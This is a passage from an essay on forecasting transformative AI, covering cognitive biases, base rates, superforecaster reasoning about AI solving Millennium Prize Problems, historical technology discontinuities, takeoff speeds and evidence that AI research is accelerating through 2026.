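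The size of the effect may well be different for AI, because it varies with the subject and with experience. People make better estimates about investments than about economic growth, and Israelis who had lived through hyperinflation judged inflation better than Canadians did. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that the error was smaller among those with more mathematical knowledge and when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth is a straight line. Many people who argue about a singularity regularly look at such graphs, so they are probably less prone to the bias than the public.

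The bias can also favour people who expect a singularity. In another experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, people watched duckweed spread exponentially over a simulated pond and overestimated how long it would take to cover the whole surface. Someone who underestimates the growth of computing power should likewise expect it to run into limits on money or electricity later than it will. The bottom row of the table suggests that people also miss how much a lower growth rate would change the outcome. There is much less evidence on how people judge the self-accelerating growth that a mathematical singularity needs. Teichman and Zamir suspect that people misjudge other curves in the same way, but note that few researchers have studied this.

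### The end-of-history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) propose that people underestimate how much they will change. They argue that people of every age know they used to be different but feel they have now become who they will always be.

The first study recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website. They filled in a short personality questionnaire, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. The people looking forward consistently expected less change than the people looking back reported. The same pattern appeared in the values of 2,717 people, and in the favourite music, food, holidays,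 hobbies and best friends of 7,130.

Nobody followed the 30-year-olds until they were 40, so the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues took a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart, and calculated how well the two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning no change. The result was 0.52, very close to the 0.51 from people's memories, while predictions gave 0.65. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, finds this unconvincing, partly because the survey used a different personality test.

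Jarrett's other objection is harder to answer. A person may be sure that their personality will change without knowing whether they will become more or less outgoing, so their best single guess is no change. Berreby, writing for Big Think, reports a similar point about preferences from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing in ten years. The most likely answer for each one is "the same", so a sensible person would predict no change for each, even though they expect two changes on average. This could also explain why predictions agreed too well with present scores, since good forecasts usually vary less than the outcomes do.

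Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They simply asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten, and still found a gap between reported and predicted change. That result is the best evidence for a real illusion, though it again depends on memory. In a final experiment with 170 people, those pricing a concert ten years from now by their current favourite band offered 61% more than others would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. This evidence is weaker because, as Jarrett points out, people know what their old favourite band went on to record.

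The illusion is about oneself, so it may not shape how people picture a society with advanced AI. If it did, they would imagine the citizens of 2050 with today's tastes and values, living among much better machines. SciTechDaily reports the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven's view that people don't hold this belief about others, and Jarrett doubts that the finding can be extended to human culture. Sheri Lynn Brown, for example, expected other people to change when she told ARCO that marriage would be gone in a century.

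Ellenberg's argument may be more useful here than the illusion itself. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten familiar institutions a 30% chance of disappearing after transformative AI arrives. If she describes the most likely fate of each, all ten survive, and her future looks like the present with better machines. Yet she expects about three to disappear, and if their fates are independent, the chance that all ten survive is under 3%. She has made no error about any single institution, so any mistake lies in reading her description as a forecast for all ten together.

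### Anchoring and status quo bias

Anchoring is the tendency for a starting figure to influence an estimate, even when the figure deserves little weight. In a paper on how people judge global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an interview with an expert on some dangerous threshold. The expert is 99% confident that it lies above 500 terawatts and 99% confident that it lies below 80,000. When asked about 10 terawatts, the expert answers "Impossible". The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in risk assessment, questioned experts this way, and Yudkowsky considers the method very prone to error. An expert who has settled on one figure may adjust too little when asked for a range around it.

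A forecaster who starts from today's economy and adjusts it for AI may stop too soon in the same way. But someone who has just read a scenario of superhuman AI in 2027 starts from that scenario instead, and may adjust too little from it. The effect could therefore make forecasts too radical as easily as too conservative.

Answers about extreme risks seem to depend heavily on the format people use to give them. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about a long-run forecasting tournament, points out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were roughly a million times lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. The commenter attributes this to anchoring, but it may instead be that most people had no settled estimate. Either way, the gap is too large to treat a single survey figure as what the public believes.

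Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. Strictly, it concerns people's choices rather than their expectations, so it can explain a forecast only in combination with wishful thinking. For example, someone who would hate to see paid work disappear may persuade themselves that it won't. Researchers could test this by asking the same people what they want and what they expect, then checking whether the answers are correlated. ARCO's advertisement can't provide that test because ARCO asked only about wishes.

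### Strangeness, distance and reputation

Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without examining the argument for it. The heuristic sometimes works. Anyone who dismissed Marty Bohen's whole letter as silly would have been right about the round buildings and wrong about the pocket computer. But strangeness depends on what the listener is used to, and even an accurate prediction of a future changed by machines smarter than people would sound strange.

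A fair test would describe the same forecast to two groups in different ways. One group might read that the supply of skilled labour will double every year, and the other that artificial minds will soon outnumber human ones. If both descriptions imply the same numbers but people believe the duller one much more readily, they are reacting to the strangeness of the other.

Psychological distance may explain a different pattern, in which believers accept an enormous change in general but leave it out of the details. The idea is that people picture remote events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. Someone can then agree that AI will "change everything" by 2050 but, when asked to describe an ordinary Tuesday that year, fill in the commute and the office from memory. If distance is responsible, people should describe daily life in more specific and less familiar terms when told that the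 same change will come next year instead of in 2050.

The last explanation is that people may publicly predict less change than they expect, which need not involve any mistake in their thinking. A civil servant or professor who forecasts the end of paid work risks looking foolish, and so may publish something milder. If so, anonymous forecasts should be bolder than signed ones. In some circles the incentive is the opposite, because a startling prediction about AI can attract readers or investors. Anonymity should make those forecasts milder.

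### Telling bias from ignorance and caution

A person who forecasts less AI progress than the trend implies may not understand compounding, may never have seen the trend, or may have good reasons to expect it to end. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could ask people for a forecast, then show them a measured series, such as the computing power used to train leading AI systems. The experimenter would ask where the series will be in five years if the percentage growth rate stays the same, and then what people actually expect. If their answer to the first of these questions is far too low, even with a calculator, that is good evidence of exponential growth bias. If they answer it correctly and then raise their original forecast, they had lacked information.

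People who answer correctly and still expect a lower figure think that growth will slow, and we can judge that view only by their reasons for it. Thorstad, for example, accepts the growth in computing power but doubts that intelligence keeps pace with it, so it would be a mistake to call his view exponential blindness.

Asking people whether they have made the mistake won't reveal much. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish conceptual problems from arithmetical ones that a pocket calculator can fix. They found that participants greatly overrated their own accuracy. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people even overrated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth with a spreadsheet.

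A biased forecast can still turn out to be right. US coronavirus cases reached about 200,000 at the end of March 2020. Had they kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the US population by early May. Someone who couldn't compound, and just added the latest day's new cases again for each later day, would have come much closer to the actual total. Similarly, someone could underestimate where a trend in AI progress leads because of bad arithmetic, and still be right because progress slowed.

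Reasonable caution is the hardest of these to tell from bias, because both produce lower forecasts and a cautious person can be unlucky. Over many forecasts, well-judged caution should produce some that are too high and some that are too low. People who know the trend and still forecast too low year after year, on measures that don't all move together, are probably biased.

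## When assuming continuity is the right default

There is a sensible argument for expecting little change, so a person who does so isn't necessarily bad at arithmetic or afraid of looking foolish. Most features of the world persist from one year to the next, and people trust vivid stories of change too much. A forecaster should therefore start from the rate at which similar changes have happened before, and depart from it only on specific evidence. This is mostly good advice, but each premise has limits.

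### Persistence, stories and base rates

The assumption that institutions will persist is almost indisputable over one year but much weaker over a century. Suppose an institution has a 98% chance of surviving any given year. It then has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. If ARCO had asked about 1977, "much the same as now" would have been an excellent answer. For 2076, a sensible writer would have expected many such institutions to disappear, without knowing which. Real institutions don't all face the same risk, however; marriage, for example, has outlasted many governments.

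The distrust of vivid stories has experimental support. Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on global risks describes a test that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities because the invasion made the story more believable. But adding the invasion can't make the story more probable, because the two countries suspend relations in every future where both events happen.

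Many scenarios about AI can seem more likely than they are because each step is likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. This is a reason to doubt that particular scenario, but many others may lead to the same result.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. To update a base rate, a forecaster converts it to odds and multiplies by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. If the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, evidence that is five times more likely if the event is coming raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Evidence that is only 1.2 times more likely raises the probability to about 12%. A forecaster who starts from the base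 rate can therefore be justified in moving far from it after one strong piece of evidence.

### How a superforecaster works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "superforecaster" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, plus some very accurate performers on a public forecasting site. One of these superforecasters, Dan Mayland, co-wrote the paper and explained his methods to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

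One question was what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked the wording for what he calls "almost legalistic" details that might decide the answer. He then checked how the question's writers had calculated their starting figure, 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024, and noticed that it covered only one company, Waymo. Next he looked at how earlier technologies had spread, and judged that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of an S-curve. Finally he did a "pre-mortem", in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. Lax regulation might have let Tesla switch on a whole fleet at once, or an accident might have turned regulators against the cars.

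Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which is almost exactly what 0.27% becomes after doubling every year. His 2027 figure was well below the experts' median of 7.3% because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow things down, yet he was still forecasting a 64-fold increase in six years. Assuming continuity can produce a forecast like that if the growth rate is what stays constant.

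Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, which is a good reason to take their habits seriously. But elections and wars recur, so forecasters have many past cases to draw on, and for some questions about AI there are no past cases.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003.

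The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar figures. Experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave about 30% or less, and another quarter gave about 81% or more.

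Many of the low forecasters pointed out that people had solved only one problem in 25 years. Their argument can be turned into numbers, though what follows is an illustration and not the panel's method. Six problems stayed open for 25 years each, and the Poincaré conjecture for about three, which makes 153 problem-years and one solution. If each open problem has a 1 in 153 chance of falling in any year, the six together have a chance of about 3.9% a year. The chance of at least one solution within t years is then

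1 − e^(−6t/153)

From September 2025, t is about 2.3 years for the 2027 deadline, 5.3 for 2030 and 15.3 for 2040, which gives 9%, 19% and 45% respectively.

Mayland rejected the count of one in 25 years because the problems are much older than the prize, perhaps a century old on average. Seven problems at a hundred years each make about 700 problem-years, still with one solution, which lowers the chances to 2%, 4% and 12%.

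| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in 153 problem-years | 9% | 19% | 45% |
| One solution in 700 problem-years | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The top row gives the chance of a solution by anyone, whereas the experts judged the chance of a solution in which AI did an important part of the work. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, though they look very close for 2027 and 2030. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38%, apparently in late 2025. Multiplying the top row by 38% gives only 3%, 7% and 17%, so the median expert already expected much more from AI than the record of solved problems would support.

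### Choosing the reference class

The first two rows of the table use the same single event but differ by a factor of about four because they count different years. This illustrates the standard objection to base rates, which is that any event belongs to many classes of past cases, so a forecaster who wants a low number can usually find a class that gives one. For example, counting the Millennium problems that AI had solved by 2025 would have given zero.

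In one respect, the low forecasters' 25 years were a better choice than Mayland's century. The Clay Institute picked these problems because every attempt to solve them had failed, so the years before 2000 could not include a solution. Famous problems that mathematicians solved in 1950 or 1995 were never candidates for the list. Counting the years before 2000 therefore makes hard problems look harder than they are.

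However, one event is very little data. The usual 95% confidence interval for a yearly rate based on a single event runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to five and a half times it. For the 153 problem-years, that gives a probability of anywhere from under 2% to 96% by 2040. Other evidence should easily outweigh a base rate this uncertain.

Mayland did depart from his default. The biggest influence on his forecast was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and calls that part of the job "a bullshit filter, essentially". He also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040, and reminded himself that a problem can be extremely hard for people and easier for a machine. Moving from 4% to 40% for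 2030 requires evidence about 14 times as likely if AI was going to succeed by then as if it was not. Starting from 19%, the evidence would need to be only about three times as likely.

Other forecasters had specific evidence for the opposite view. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Another, an expert in the field, wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind. This may have been a fair description of AI in September 2025, but as a forecast for 2030 it assumed that AI would stay at the same level. The high forecasters, who cited rapid progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on research-level test questions, assumed that AI would keep improving at the same rate. The Forecasting Research Institute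 found that most of the high forecasters either ignored base rates or argued that AI had changed the situation, which amounts to claiming that human mathematicians working alone were no longer the right reference class.

### What happened in 2026

AI settled one of the problems less than a year after the survey closed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that it can, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A computer has checked the proof. The solution came about two months later than Hassabis had predicted, and from a rival company.

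Some people dispute whether this was the intended problem, because the agents' proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid. According to a Taiwanese news report, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), some critics call the specially designed force a loophole, and OpenAI will not claim the prize.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and 陳 reports that Lean's maintainers confirmed it the next day.

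One solution does not show that a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of one by 2027 was wrong, since such events happen one time in ten. Two are harder to attribute to chance, because at a constant rate of one solution in 153 problem-years, the probability of two or more within 14 months is about one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the solutions were independent chance events, but they were not, because AI had become able to do work that only people had done before. A base rate is reliable only while the process that produced the past cases stays the same.

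The base rate treated every problem as equally likely to be solved in every year, so it also ignored signs of progress that had nothing to do with AI. Both teams working on Navier–Stokes relied heavily on methods that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed in the preceding years. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed the equations could break down in this way. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) reports a growing expectation beforehand that someone might soon resolve the problem.

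### Why "not by 2027" may still count as correct

Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a solution to appear first in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the work. A prize by the end of 2027 therefore required publication by the end of 2025. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its release, the two years would have run until November 2028.

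Even the 2030 deadline could be tight. The proof would have to be published by the end of 2028, and the Poincaré prize was awarded more than seven years after Perelman's first paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, says the announcement of the Riemann proof has "enormous historic significance". The institute also expects that the proof will be arduous for humans to understand, and defends the "unhurried" evaluation. It can change its rules, but nothing in the update suggests that it will.

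However, the panel's question did not strictly require a prize. Its terms, which Murphy and colleagues print, call for credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, had found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is "No". The December update is quite close to such a report. Mayland read the question as requiring the Clay Institute's full approval, and the Forecasting Research Institute may do the same, but a more generous reading would make the answer for 2027 "Yes".

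The choice greatly affects the scores. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If the answer is "No", Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.01. Someone who had foreseen in September 2025 exactly what AI was about to do, and had given a probability of 90%, would score 0.81. A good score on this question would show that the forecaster was skilled at reading rules, but it would reveal very little about whether they understood AI.

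It would also be a success for the assumption of continuity. The forecast assumed that both the Clay Institute and mathematics would continue at their usual pace, and so far it has been right about the institute but wrong about mathematics. The evidence about the institute was much better, because it had published its rules, whereas the pace of mathematics was inferred from one solved problem.

The Riemann proof is a single case, and it attracts attention because the outcome was so startling. Few people write about the thousands of questions on which nothing happened and the base rate predicted well. Forecasters should still use base rates, but they should also ask what produced the past cases and whether those causes are still at work. In 2025 there was decent evidence that the causes were changing in mathematics.

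### Is this century likely to be special?

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same kind of argument on a much larger scale in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He argues against the claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be, meaning roughly the time when people can do the most good with their resources. In its simplest form, his objection is that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, any particular century has a 1 in n chance of being the most influential, or 1 in 10,000 if civilisation lasts a million years. MacAskill grants that there is evidence for the claim, but thinks it is too weak to overcome such low odds. He adds that people's power to influence events has been growing and will probably continue to grow, so the most influential time is more likely to be in the future.

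MacAskill's argument is about influence rather than the speed of change, so a century in which a singularity arrived might not be very influential in his sense if nobody could steer it. But critics of the singularity can borrow his reasoning to argue that enormous breaks in history are rare, that there are a great many centuries, and that people who expect such a break in their own are probably flattering themselves.

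The borrowed argument has the same weakness as every base rate, because it treats all centuries as alike until someone shows otherwise. Evidence can also overturn such low odds very quickly. Any given century was very unlikely to be the one in which people first walked on the Moon, but in July 1969 a newspaper report was enough to show that the twentieth century was the one. So the disagreement is about how good the evidence about this century is.

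In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, which sounds like an ordinary future. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Nothing that left Earth could reach another galaxy in that time to find more. Growth at 2% would therefore have to stop within 8,200 years, a short time compared with how long humans have existed.

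Steady growth of 2% a year can't have started long ago. In Roodman's figures, world output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, and growth at 2% a year would produce that increase in only about 540 years. Anyone who calls 2% growth normal is therefore choosing a few recent centuries as the reference class, and compared with all earlier centuries, the present is already very strange.

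That is a good reply to someone who rejects a singularity merely because it would make the present unusual, but it is a poor guide to timing. If growth at 2% must end within the next 82 centuries, and is equally likely to end in any of them, the chance that it ends in the next one is about 1.2%. The economy may hit a limit much sooner. If it can grow no more than a trillionfold, growth at 2% can last only about 1,400 more years, and the chance rises to about 7%. Both figures are far above one in 10,000, but still too low to persuade many people to expect a break in their lifetimes.

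Karnofsky's arithmetic also doesn't determine the direction of the change. He lists stagnation and collapse as possibilities alongside an explosion of growth, and his calculation is consistent with an economy that gradually stops growing over the next few centuries. He needs separate evidence about AI to argue for a singularity this century. Growth of 2% a year until 2050 would make the economy about 60% larger than today's, and the argument about atoms gives no reason to doubt that forecast.

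## Measuring a jump and giving it weight in a forecast

Karnofsky's arithmetic doesn't show whether growth of 2% a year will end gradually or abruptly. One way to judge is by how often other long-running trends have broken. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collected such breaks from the history of technology and revised the collection until 2021. The group calls them discontinuities, which are jumps in a measure of progress that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. The size of a discontinuity is that number of years.

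AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Five years ago a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year. A new invention has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred large. It adds "robust" when a researcher judged the old trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

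### What AI Impacts found

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. They then looked for historical data on related measures and ended up with 38 trends. Grace (2020), who led the work, reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events each caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend.

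Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress in one step. But it found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was equivalent to 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message, which had previously taken over a week by ship. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so by Grace's reckoning, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

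Some famous advances were not jumps by this measure. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which is about a 2% chance over 20 years. This is almost certainly too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers were looking for jumps and chose their cases accordingly. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound. But someone worried about AI watches many measures. If they followed a hundred independent ones, each with a one in a thousand chance of a large jump per year, they would have nearly a 10% chance of seeing at least one in a given year. A surprising graph is therefore weaker evidence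 if someone picked it from a hundred unremarkable ones.

Large, robust jumps were rare, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none had a large discontinuity. Jumps may be less common where many people are already trying hard to improve the measure, but six trends are too few to be sure.

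AI might be unlike ships and bridges. Grace (2015) listed reasons some observers gave for expecting a leap: a single insight can transform a piece of software, the insight can be used without building a factory, intelligence may have simple ingredients, and programs might speed up their own improvement. We can't tell from the historical cases whether these reasons are good, since only two of the 38 trends were about AI.

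### Jumps, faster growth and thresholds

Steady exponential growth can transform the world without any discontinuity, because every point lies exactly where the old trend put it.

The rate of growth can also change without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, but no single record was ten years ahead of the straight line that AI Impacts fitted to the whole history. More often the two happen together. Grace found a fairly sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, after a 140-year jump in 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct began to rise 14 times as fast as before. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up,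 a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rate of each part stays the same. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Unless something else changes, this sort of acceleration stops once the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the total.

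A gradual improvement can also produce a jump in some other measure by crossing a threshold. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, which was worth about 350 years of progress in crossing speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have made the crossing in 1903 at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

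### A continuous takeoff can still be fast

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this will probably happen without a discontinuity. Before anyone builds an AI that can do something extremely well, someone will probably build one that does it fairly well, and that weaker version will already be changing the economy. When many people compete to build something valuable, one team doesn't usually find a huge improvement that all the others missed.

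Those who expect a sudden takeoff often point to human evolution. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, so a small change in an AI might matter just as much. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies select their systems for usefulness at every step. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises in abilities that companies measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody deliberately trains or tests.

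Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 26 years to double. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of 19% a year for four years, far beyond anything in the history of the world economy. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one, the economy would be 16 times as large after 15 years without ever having jumped. People would have had a warning, but half of those doublings would have come in the last three years. The same applies to research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

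So a person can expect change to be gradual, with no sudden jumps, and still expect it to produce a world that looks nothing like the present one.

The two can be hard to tell apart because the size of a jump depends on which curve a forecaster was extending. AI Impacts normally extends a straight line or an exponential. By that method, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 discontinuities of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876. A hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, fits the same data with none. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was 400 years ahead of the exponential but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. That hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a bigger ship for four decades.

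### Thirty-two problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100, including the Riemann hypothesis, had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

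In AI Impacts' units, this is a discontinuity of at least 34 years. Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of the problems in those 34 years. At that rate, 32 would have taken just over 35 years, but it took half a year to resolve them. The discontinuity would count as large only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer in the earlier period. A sceptic who took the record year as the normal pace would get a jump of seven and a half years, which is too small for the group to report. The count also gives every problem the same weight, though the Riemann hypothesis matters far more than most of the others.

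These results probably do not come only from disproving claims that had easy counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

But a jump in solved problems doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose a machine's mathematical ability rises by ten points a year, people have already solved nearly every problem that requires less than 100 points, and the famous open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 140. The machine solves none of them at 90 points, and still none a year later at 100. The next year, at 110, it solves a quarter of them, though it improved no faster than before. Open problems are especially likely to produce such a jump, because people have already solved the ones within their reach.

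The order of events fits this explanation fairly well. Fortune (2026) traces the results back to mid-2025, when AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest successes in mathematics as answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left behind many problems of very uneven difficulty. By then AI had also settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one set of polynomials can undo another. The Riemann result came last. These steps are in a sensible order of difficulty, but nobody has a scale that shows how far apart they are, so AI's ability may also have begun to improve faster along the way.

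A model's failures also help measure the size of a jump. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an October 2026 release in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. About 63% of these were full solutions, and most of the rest settled special cases. A model far better than every human mathematician should have solved many more. A success rate of around 9% looks more like that of a model that had moved a little way into the range of difficulty where the open problems lie.

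The same release suggests another reason for the sudden rise. Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A mathematician who becomes good enough to solve one of these problems may still need years for each, but a company with a good enough model can try 4,000 at once. Some of the jump therefore comes from an increase in the number of problems that anyone seriously attempted.

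A forecaster who had correctly predicted how capable AI models would be in 2026 could still have missed all of this. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. It is harder to predict which real-world results will come at which point on the line. In 2024, nobody knew what benchmark score would correspond to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

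The count went from growing by less than one problem a year to growing at a rate of 64 a year, at least a seventyfold increase. At that rate, the list will run out in about a year, and the count will then stop rising however good the models become.

### A faster rate of improvement

Finding out whether ability itself sped up requires a measure that also registers progress below the threshold. METR had one when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before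 on well-specified tasks.

That would be two years' worth of progress in one year. It would count as a discontinuity of less than one year, far below the ten-year cut-off. But it is a change in the rate of progress, and if it lasts, it matters much more than many of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection.

The figure is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. That drop may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. The units are also arbitrary,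 so gaining twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean improving twice as fast at anything a customer or a scientist would care about.

Whether the data show a jump or a change of rate depends partly on which models they cover. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone with data on only the publicly released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Data on Anthropic's internal models make that argument very hard to maintain and suggest a faster rate instead.

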